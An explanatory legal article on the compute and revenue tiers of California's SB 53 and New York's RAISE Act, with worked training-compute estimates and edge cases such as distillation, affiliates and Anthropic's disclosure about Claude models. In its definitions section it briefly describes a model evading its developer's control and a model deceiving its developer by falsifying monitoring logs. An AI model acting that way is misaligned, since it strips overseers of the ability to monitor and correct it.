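# Frontier developers and large frontier developers: the compute and revenue tiers in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

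## The two laws and their two tiers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws about the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. Both require these companies to publish information about their models and report serious incidents to the state. Both also sort the companies into two tiers. The amount of computation used to train a company's models determines whether the law covers it, and the company's revenue determines whether it has the lighter or heavier set of duties. The two laws use the same figures for both tests and nearly identical wording.

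Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2025, and the law has applied since 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. In a memorandum quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature to change the bill.

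New York made the change through a chapter amendment, a bill that rewrites a newly signed law under a deal between the governor and legislature. Lawmakers introduced it on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill's text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the December article and replaces it with a new one, with effect from 1 January 2027. Much of the new article comes from California's SB 53. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the definition of a covered model as "lifted nearly verbatim" from that law. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 may therefore give thresholds that no longer apply.

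### What the laws are for

The California legislature explained its reasoning in the opening findings of SB 53, which the archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It found that the major developers already published documents on how they manage extreme risks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. SB 53 makes publishing these documents compulsory. New York's legislature adopted the same finding in almost the same words.

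Neither law requires a company to get a model approved before release or sets a safety standard that a model has to pass. New York does require developers in its upper tier to register, but the registration concerns the company's identity and ownership. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), called the bill "very light-touch" because it requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks but doesn't prescribe a particular standard. Three of the experts behind the report that Newsom's government drew on used the phrase "trust but verify" in a statement that the California Governor's Office published in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

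As Cooley notes, the December text of the RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required a yearly independent audit. The March rewrite removed both provisions.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory disclosure, because detailed rules would soon fall behind such a fast-moving technology. This is a case for requiring only disclosure, though the state would then mostly be holding a company to commitments it wrote for itself.

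SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and provides for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The RAISE Act has no counterpart to either provision, and CalCompute is unrelated to the tiers.

### Who runs them

In California, the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports and confidential summaries of certain risk assessments. Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which alone can change the definitions.

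New York gives most of the administration to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office receives the reports, keeps a public list of registered developers and can write rules, including ones that add reporting requirements. No California agency has a comparable power under SB 53. The office can also levy a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that fails to register. For the larger penalties, the New York Attorney General has to bring a civil action.

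Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the first full-time appointment to New York's AI oversight office in September 2026. The office, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

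### Four terms

Both laws rest on the same few definitions, and the details decide a good deal.

A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A system that a hospital trains only on X-ray images to spot fractures is not a foundation model, so neither law would cover it, however much computation its training used.

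*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. It does not depend on how quickly those operations are performed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations, the figure in both laws. A hundred thousand such chips, running without any losses, would perform the same number of operations in under twelve days.

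*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, meaning a foundation model above the 10^26 line, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and the model has to be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
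- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The risk that a model could coach an attacker through making enough nerve agent to kill a few hundred people in a railway station fits the definition, unless the same information is already publicly accessible in a similar form from another source. A thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each, all committed with the help of a model, would not fit, because no single incident reaches the threshold even though the losses total $2 billion. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Both laws also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model's own contribution was not material.

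A *critical safety incident* is something that has happened, where a catastrophic risk is something that might. There are four kinds:

- somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
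- a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category requires no actual harm. It would cover a model that, in ordinary use, falsifies the logs its developer relies on to monitor it, provided that the behaviour also points to a higher catastrophic risk. The same conduct in a test designed to provoke it does not count. By contrast, if thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the theft alone is not a critical safety incident in either state. The harm requirement was at least partly deliberate. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the late changes that answered opponents of SB 53 included narrowing some categories to events that actually result in harm.

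### The two tests

A company is a *frontier developer* if it has trained, or has begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that are under common control with it) together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Revenue matters only if a company meets the compute test, so a company can be a large frontier developer, a frontier developer that is not large, or neither.

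| Position | Model above 10^26 operations, trained or begun? | Group revenue in the preceding calendar year | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not covered | No | Any amount | No duties as a developer |
| Lower tier: frontier developer | Yes | $500 million or less | Basic disclosure and incident reporting |
| Upper tier: large frontier developer | Yes | More than $500 million | The same, plus a published risk framework and further duties, with civil penalties for violations |

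A retailer that has $50 billion in sales but has never trained a model of this size is in the top row. A start-up with $5 million in revenue moves into the middle row once it begins a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations.

The tests apply to whoever trains the model. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies that "develop or deploy" frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. A company that only offers its customers another firm's unmodified model is not a frontier developer, because it has not trained a model.

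New York narrows its coverage in two ways that California does not. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, along with Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. Cooley finds no express territorial limit or comparable academic exemption in SB 53, but adds that California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state.

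### Not only companies above $500 million

The RAISE Act requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report incidents within 72 hours. Yet press reports and law-firm notes often describe the two laws as if they applied only to developers that meet the revenue test. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) said that the duties in the RAISE Act fall on developers "with more than $500 million in annual revenue". Ten months later, Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) said that the Act "covers companies with over $500 million in annual revenue" and, in the same sentence, that it requires incident reports within 72 hours.

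Lawyers also make this mistake. Loring (2026) wrote in *New York's RAISE Act* that lawmakers would replace the original thresholds with "a $500 million revenue requirement", which leaves out the lower tier. Davis Polk correctly describes the "two-tiered requirements" at the start of its summary of the RAISE Act, but later writes that "large developers" must report incidents.

Both statutes require "a frontier developer", without the word "large", to report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 likewise says that developers that reach only the compute threshold must still publish a high-level transparency report, and that any frontier developer must report incidents. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), published on the day of the signing, was nearly right in describing incident reporting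 "for both big and small models", but the laws sort developers by revenue, not models by size.

A small laboratory in the lower tier already has duties under these laws, and would miss them if it assumed that the laws cover only large developers. The mistake is understandable because the heavier duties, New York's registration and the civil penalties all belong to the upper tier, and those are the parts that make news.

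### What SB 53's findings say about smaller companies

In finding (k) of SB 53, the first of two findings that explain its treatment of smaller companies, the legislature called for legislation that tracks the frontier of AI research and alerts policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems, "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Neither law covers a small company behind the frontier, because it does not meet the compute test. The finding's wording does not extend to a small company at the frontier, which SB 53 places in the lower tier. The revenue test then identifies the companies able to take on more obligations. According to the section on the yearly review, the "large frontier developer" definition is meant to cover "well-resourced frontier developers".

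In the other passage, finding (n), the legislature acknowledges that this arrangement may not last. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that additional legislation may be needed at that time.

For now, SB 53 applies to models below the compute threshold only when a frontier developer makes them. It encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller foundation models. Its whistleblower chapter protects frontier developers' safety staff when they report catastrophic risks from a foundation model of any size. A company that has never begun a training run on the scale of 10^26 operations has no developer duties under either law, however dangerous its models are.

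## The compute test: who is a frontier developer

Both statutes base the compute test on two definitions, one for the model and one for the company that trains it. A foundation model is a frontier model if it "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to exceed that threshold. The one relevant difference between the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act and AGORA's copy of SB 53 is that only the RAISE Act defines "person".

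The model definition is in the past tense. A large run can take months to pass 10^26 operations, so this definition alone would not cover a company for most of the time it spent building the model. The words "initiated" and "intends" close this gap. A company that begins a run planned for 3 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day. A company that plans to use 8 × 10^25 is not, but if it later extends the run, it becomes one when it passes 10^26.

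Neither statute explains how to establish what a company intended. The obvious evidence would be training plans, budgets and chip reservations, all of which a run of this size generates in quantity. Davis Wright Tremaine advises organizations to determine whether their training "exceeds or is intended to exceed" the threshold.

A partly trained model is a harder case, because its developer already counts as a frontier developer while the model may not yet be a frontier model. Suppose a run planned for 3 × 10^26 operations has reached 6 × 10^25 when thieves copy the weights, and someone is injured as a result. The developer must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models, and on a literal reading it doesn't have one yet. But the definition of a developer refers to a person who has initiated the training of "a frontier model", which makes sense only if the term can include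 a model still in training. This broader reading fits the purpose of the laws better, and SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes.

### Counting to 10^26

For most language models, developers can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

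Training a dense model (one that uses all of its parameters on every token) with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25, operations. This is 4% below the 10^26 threshold, so it would not be a frontier model.

The developer then applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. If this stage takes 5 × 10^24 operations, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26 and exceeds the 10^26 threshold. Under both statutes, the count "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications".

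The example is close enough to the line for the details of the reinforcement learning to matter. Generating an attempt requires only forward passes, at 2 operations per parameter per token, while learning from it takes the full 6. If the model generates about 1.56 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them, the 5 × 10^24 operations divide like this:

| Stage | Operations per parameter per token | Operations | Running total |
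|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 6 | 9.6 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 6 | 3.75 × 10^24 | 9.975 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating the attempts | 2 | 1.25 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^26 |

A developer that counted only the updates would put the model just under 10^26. But the statutes refer to "computing for" reinforcement learning, which requires generating attempts as well as updating the model, so the natural reading includes both.

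Suppose a company has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. Together they would perform 8 × 10^18 useful operations a second and take 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days, to reach 10^26. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, this would cost about $139 million, so a small company would not reach the threshold unknowingly. But a company that had already spent 139 days on the original run in the example could cross it with about one more week of computing, and might not realize that the extra week had brought it under the law.

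The rule of thumb gives only an estimate, and three features of real training runs can move a model across the compute threshold or mislead outsiders who try to estimate its total compute.

Many models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, the formula counts only the parameters active for each token. Training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, on 40 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That is a quarter of the compute used for the dense model above, even though this model is four times as large.

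Developers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, the 6 in the formula becomes 8, and the original run in the example takes 1.28 × 10^26 operations. Neither statute addresses whether repeated operations count, but the definition refers to the computing power used, which suggests that they do. Engineers commonly report the lower figure because it better measures useful work.

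Both laws count "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of precision, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. But a chip can typically perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. An outsider who knows how many chips a company used and for how long, but not the number format, could therefore misestimate the total number of operations by a factor of two or more.

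### New versions of the same model

Developers often make a new version by continuing to train the old one. Suppose a company trains version 1 with 7 × 10^25 operations, adds 1.5 × 10^25 to make version 2, and adds another 2 × 10^25 to make version 3. The totals for versions 2 and 3 are 8.5 × 10^25 and 1.05 × 10^26. Only version 3 is a frontier model, although no single training run exceeded 10^26 operations.

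If the company instead makes two branches from version 1, one for programming and one for medicine, and uses 2 × 10^25 operations on each, each branch has a total of 9 × 10^25. The definition applies to a model, so the work on one branch shouldn't count toward the other. Neither statute has a rule for merging the branches afterwards by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computing but produces a model that draws on 1.1 × 10^26 operations of training.

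Even a small amount of fine-tuning adds to a model's compute total, but a developer owes a new transparency report only when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Neither statute defines that phrase. Large frontier developers must explain in their published risk frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

### Building on another company's model

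Many companies start from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the parameters for others to download. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, then uses another 10^22 operations to fine-tune it for drafting contracts.

Under the counting rule alone, the start-up might be a frontier developer. The count includes "the original training run", and the rule does not require that the same company carried out that run. On this reading, the contract-drafting model is also a frontier model, with a total of slightly more than 3 × 10^26 operations.

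The developer definition, however, supports the narrower reading, which is the stronger of the two. It depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and the start-up has used one ten-thousandth of the required amount. The wider reading could be defended by arguing that the person only has to meet the "technical specifications" in the model definition, and that these include the original run, but this leaves little purpose for the words "the person has used". The narrower reading also fits California's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

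Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. That conclusion doesn't cover a company that changes a model's parameters. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the compute count as including the original training run and later modifications, but doesn't discuss what happens when different companies carry them out.

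On the narrower reading, three start-ups that modify other companies' models would come out as follows:

| Original developer's compute | Start-up's own compute | Total behind the model | Is the start-up a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^22 | Just over 3 × 10^26 | No |
| 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | No |
| 3 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 | Yes |

The middle row shows a gap. Training the finished model took more than 10^26 operations, but neither company used that much on its own, so nobody owes a transparency report or an incident report for it. This arrangement becomes easier to imagine as open-weight models get larger and reinforcement learning takes up more of the total training compute.

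The answer changes if the company doing the fine-tuning is already a frontier developer because of another model. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", and the provision doesn't require the existing model to be its own. A large laboratory that released the contract-drafting model might therefore have to publish a report if the fine-tuning was substantial, whereas the start-up would not.

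### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the threshold, but the student may acquire much of the ability of a teacher trained with a hundred times as much compute.

When a model is distilled, the compute used to train the teacher probably doesn't count toward the student's total. The student has its own parameters, so it isn't a modified version of the teacher in the way that a fine-tuned model is of the original. New York's December 2025 text had a separate rule for distilled models, but the March rewrite dropped it. A company that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, but one that distils somebody else's model may have no duties.

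It is less clear whether a developer must count the computing power used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model had used an earlier model of the same size to write 10 trillion of its training tokens. Writing them would take 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 8 × 10^24 operations, and adding this to the original run would give 1.04 × 10^26. These operations might count because "shall include" introduces a list that needn't be complete. But the definition covers the computing power a developer used to train the model, and writing training text looks like preparation, much like collecting and cleaning web pages. The second argument seems better, though neither statute settles the question.

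The distinction is hard to apply because the same work can fit either description. A developer might have a model attempt a million problems, keep the correct solutions, and train the model on them. If this is reinforcement learning, the computing for all million attempts counts. If the developer calls it generating synthetic data and then fine-tuning, it can argue that only the fine-tuning counts. In the worked example, generating the attempts took 1.25 × 10^24 operations, and leaving those out brought the model below the threshold.

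Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* criticizes regulatory frameworks for often leaving out the compute used for distillation, synthetic data, reward models (which score another model's outputs) and training for reasoning after the initial stage. Developers rely on these methods much more than they did when the European Union drafted its AI Act. At that time, the initial training stage accounted for 90 to 99% of total training compute, and the total was a reasonable guide to what a model could do. The criticism applies only in part to the two state laws, because they expressly count reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model to reason. The compute used to run a reward model during that stage most naturally counts too. It is equally uncertain whether the laws count the compute used to train the reward model or to generate synthetic data.

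### Affiliates that share the training

Suppose two subsidiaries of one parent company divide the work. The first uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training run, and the second takes over the model and uses 4 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but neither subsidiary has used more than 10^26.

Both laws pool the revenue of affiliates with the words "together with its affiliates". The compute definition has no such words, although the drafters used the term "affiliate" two definitions later. A court could infer that they didn't mean to pool compute. If so, a corporate group in which no single company meets the compute test could stay out of both tiers however high its revenue, because the revenue test applies only to a company that is already a frontier developer.

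New York's definition of "person", as reproduced by IRMI, a publisher of guidance on risk and insurance, includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". Two subsidiaries that carry out successive stages of one training plan are very likely acting in concert, so New York could treat them as a single person that has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The definition might also cover two unrelated companies that agreed to develop a model together. It wouldn't cover the start-up in the middle row of the table above if the start-up downloaded a published model and had no agreement with the original developer.

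SB 53's chapter on frontier developers does not define "person". California would have to argue that the parent company used the computing power through its subsidiaries, or rely on the instruction to construe the act liberally. Either argument could succeed, particularly if a company had divided the work to avoid the law, but California has less support in its statute's text than New York has.

When a company trains its model on a cloud provider's machines, the computing power counts as the company's own use, because the definitions depend on who used the computing power to train the model, not on who owns the data centre.

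### One model is enough, but most duties follow the model

A company needs only one qualifying model to become a frontier developer, and neither statute has a provision for losing the status. A company still "has trained" a frontier model after it deletes the model or decides to make only small ones. The definition also has no starting date, so a model finished before SB 53 took effect counts. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a company can move between the two tiers but apparently can't leave them both.

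Abandoned training runs are the main uncertainty. If a company stops after 1.2 × 10^26 operations because the results are poor, it has used enough compute to be a frontier developer, even if nobody outside the company ever sees the model. If it planned to use 3 × 10^26 and stopped at 4 × 10^25, its status is less clear. It initiated the training, which suggests that it permanently became a frontier developer. But it no longer "intends" to use the remaining compute, and it never produced a model above the threshold, which suggests that it stopped being a frontier developer when it abandoned the plan.

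This hardly matters for most purposes, because a company without a frontier model has nothing to report. But it could matter in California if a company dismissed a safety engineer for reporting a catastrophic risk from one of its smaller models. The engineer's protection under SB 53's whistleblower rules could depend on whether the abandoned run had made the company a frontier developer.

Apart from the whistleblower rules, most of the duties apply only to a developer's frontier models. A developer publishes a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model, and it reports critical safety incidents that involve its frontier models. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk is also limited to frontier models, because both laws define catastrophic risk in terms of them. A large frontier developer's published risk framework and its summaries of risks from internal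 use must cover its frontier models too. For example, a company that trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and ten others with 5 × 10^25 each is a frontier developer, but it has to report only on the first model.

A model doesn't have to be on sale to be covered. A company that uses a frontier model only internally must still report critical safety incidents involving the model. It owes no transparency report, because it hasn't deployed the model. Giving outside experts access mainly to evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment either.

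### Claude models below the line

The difference between a company's status and the coverage of its models became important on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 operations, including some that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities". *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), published the same day by Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses how laboratories could coordinate the pace of development. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports that Kaplan's article repeats McCandlish's statement and that the figures were far below outside estimates. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), on the forum LessWrong, also quotes Kaplan's article as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less".

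The note also reports a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage, so the company's count covers the main stages that the statutes require. A figure for the initial stage alone would have had little bearing on either law, because a model can be below the threshold after that stage and above it by the time of release. Anthropic hasn't explained how it treats synthetic data or repeated calculations, but this would matter only for a model close to 10^26 operations.

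Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are therefore not frontier models under SB 53, and will not be under the RAISE Act when it takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report when it deploys one of them, though it can publish the same information voluntarily. It also has no duty to report a critical safety incident involving one, although California encourages it to. If Anthropic trains one of these models further and the total training compute passes 10^26 operations, the new version will be a frontier model.

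The laws may still cover Anthropic, because "most" allows for exceptions. One model trained with more than 10^26 operations, in 2026 or earlier, would make the company a frontier developer, even if the model was never released. So would starting a training run that it intended to take past 10^26.

Anthropic also didn't give figures for individual models, so outsiders can't tell which ones the laws cover. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, considers the statement consistent with more than 10^26 operations for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable released models, and probably for Opus 5.5. He puts Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below that threshold. These are uncertain guesses. He had earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations in an 8-bit format, which would have put them above the threshold.

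Neither law requires a developer to include a model's training compute in its transparency report, so the reports won't resolve this. New York's office could use its rule-making power to ask for that figure.

The disclosure also weakens the assumption that a model near the frontier of ability took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that get more ability out of the same computing. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 cut the computing needed by a factor of about three. On that estimate, a developer could now use about 10^26 operations, barely reaching the line, to match a model that once needed 3 × 10^26.

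*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that regulators should use compute to pick out models for further scrutiny, and should update the threshold and combine it with other measures as the technology changes. A threshold that misses some of the most capable models is less useful for this purpose, even if it is easy to state. Lowering it to 10^25, as some have proposed, would cover more of the Claude models, but we can't tell how many from Anthropic's statement, since "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^24.

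## The revenue test: who is a large frontier developer

A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates "collectively had annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act share this wording. The test is easy to apply to a company with billions in sales, but the details matter for developers with revenue close to $500 million and for small developers whose owners have large revenues.

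### What counts as revenue

Gross revenue is what a company earns before subtracting costs. A lab that sells $600 million of subscriptions and spends $3 billion on chips and salaries is in the upper tier despite losing $2.4 billion. A group that earns exactly $500 million is in the lower tier, because revenue has to be "in excess of" that figure.

Profit, valuation, money raised from investors and research spending don't affect whether a company is a large frontier developer. A lab that raised $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion and spent $2 billion on training would be in the lower tier if it had no revenue because it hadn't released a product.

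The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, or from customers in California or New York. If a lab's parent company sells furniture in Europe, revenue from those sales counts. New York's financial regulator, which houses the office that runs the RAISE Act, specifies which revenue counts in its cybersecurity rule. According to Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NYDFS Part 500 Gap Assessment Workbook* (2026), one test in that rule counts only revenue from business in New York, while another averages two years of revenue and includes all affiliates "regardless of location". The RAISE Act isn't this detailed, but its drafters limited it to models with a connection to New York and put no such limit on revenue, so the most natural reading is that worldwide revenue counts.

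Neither law defines "gross revenues", which leaves some kinds of income in doubt:

- A lab has $300 million in sales and earns 4% interest on $6 billion in the bank, or $240 million. Counting the interest would take it to $540 million. Company accounts usually show interest separately from revenue, but tax rules often include it in gross receipts.
- A non-profit lab lives on $600 million a year in donations. American non-profits report donations as revenue, so it might be in the upper tier, while a company that raised the same amount by selling shares would not be.
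- Customers pay a cloud provider $560 million to use a lab's model. The provider keeps 20% and passes on $448 million. Under accounting rules, the lab's revenue could be either figure, depending mainly on whether the lab or the provider controls the service before it reaches the customer.
- A lab earns $470 million during the year and also collects $60 million in December for subscriptions that run through the following year. It has received $530 million in cash, but ordinary accounting would put its revenue at $470 million.

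The accounting meaning of revenue is probably the best guide in all four cases. Companies already calculate that figure for other purposes, and lawmakers could have written their own definition if they wanted a different one.

### The calendar-year lag

The revenue test uses the last complete calendar year, so a company whose financial year ends in June has to add revenue from the last two quarters of one financial year to revenue from the first two quarters of the next.

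Suppose a lab has trained a frontier model by the start of 2026. It earned $120 million in 2025, and goes on to earn $700 million in 2026 and $450 million in 2027:

| Year | Revenue during the year | Revenue that decides the tier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $700 million | $120 million, from 2025 | Lower |
| 2027 | $450 million | $700 million, from 2026 | Upper |
| 2028 | Makes no difference until 2029 | $450 million, from 2027 | Lower |

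The lab has lighter duties in its best year than in the year its sales fall by more than a third.

Neither law gives a company time to adjust after it changes tier. If the lab releases a frontier model in California on 30 December 2026, it has to publish only the basic transparency report. If it waits until 2 January 2027, it must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and have a published risk framework. It doesn't have to publish new reports for the models it released in 2026, but the framework must cover all of its frontier models, including those. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) advises developers approaching the thresholds to begin preparing "well in advance".

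In 2028 the lab no longer has to maintain the framework, but it still has the lighter duties of a frontier developer. The state could presumably still sue over a violation from 2027.

AI companies often announce an annualized run rate, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A lab that earns $50 million in December has a run rate of $600 million, but if its monthly revenue rose in equal steps from $10 million in January, it earned $360 million that year and stays in the lower tier throughout the next. If it then keeps earning $50 million a month, it earns $600 million in the second year and enters the upper tier on the following 1 January, more than a year after it could first announce the $600 million figure.

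The lag can also last almost a year after a lab's twelve-month revenue passes $500 million. If a lab earned $495 million in 2026 and a strong January 2027 pushed its revenue for the latest twelve months past that threshold, it would remain in the lower tier until the end of 2027. In the meantime, it could release several frontier models without publishing a risk framework.

Using the previous year's revenue lets a company plan. If the test used the current year's revenue, a growing lab could be unsure of its duties until the autumn, perhaps after it had released its main model. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology considers in its yearly review how well a company can tell whether the law covers it before it begins to train or deploy a model.

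The planning advantage is weakest for developers with revenue near the threshold. Companies usually finish their annual accounts weeks or months after the year ends, so a lab with revenue of about $500 million may not know on 1 January which tier it is in, even though that tier's duties apply from that day.

### What "control" means

Whether another company is the developer's affiliate depends on control. The definition sections of the two laws don't define it, and the usual place to find a definition is each state's business law.

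California's Corporations Code has a similar definition of an affiliate, which Justia's *CA Corp Code § 150* (2015) reproduces. Under the code, control is the power to direct a corporation's "management and policies", as quoted in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code* (2025). New York has almost the same definition in its law on business combinations, in the New York State Senate's *Requirements relating to certain business combinations* (2014). Other statutes in both states add a percentage of the votes:

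| Provision | Power to direct management and policies | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| California Corporations Code, section 160 | Is control | More than 50%, for three other sections of the code only |
| California Financial Code, section 31038 | Is control | 35% is also control |
| California Financial Code, section 700(b) | Is control | 25% is also control |
| New York Business Corporation Law, section 912 | Is control | 10% creates a presumption of control |
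| New York Banking Law, section 519 | Is control | 10% creates a presumption of control |

The 35% rule comes from Public.Law's *Financial Code section 31038*, the 25% rule from an opinion letter that the California regulator DFPI publishes, and the banking rule from Public.Law's *N.Y. Banking Law Section 519*. None of these provisions governs SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The percentages vary so much that a court would have little reason to choose one over another. The most likely test is the power to direct management and policies, which appears in all five.

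That would also fit the wider pattern in American law. In *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control*, Laster (2026) examined federal and state statutes on securities, banking, insurance, utilities and takeovers, and found that they all treat control as practical power over a company, which a shareholder with less than half the votes can have. Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, was taking a side in a dispute there. Some Delaware decisions had treated 35% of the votes as an effective minimum for a minority shareholder to have control. The state's legislature has since adopted a more formal definition of a controlling stockholder, which doesn't bind courts in California or New York.

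Law firms have added little on this point. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) and Kilpatrick's alert (2025) both repeat the reference to affiliates without explaining control. Goodwin (2025) describes large frontier developers simply as those with annual gross revenues above $500 million, so a small lab with a large parent could read it and conclude that it was in the lower tier.

### Parents, funds and sister companies

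The easiest case is a lab that belongs to a large company. If the lab earns $20 million a year and its parent earns $80 billion, the lab is in the upper tier. This is true even if the parent owns only 60% of the lab, because the laws add all of an affiliate's revenue, with no reduction for partial ownership. The duties still fall on the lab. The parent is a frontier developer only if it has itself trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

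Suppose that an investment firm controls the lab. If the firm earns $600 million in management fees, the lab is in the upper tier even if it has no sales of its own. If the firm earns $100 million in fees and makes $2 billion by trading with its own money, the answer depends on whether trading gains are gross revenue, which the laws also leave open. That question may not matter if the firm also controls a supermarket chain, because the chain and the lab are under common control and the chain's sales count.

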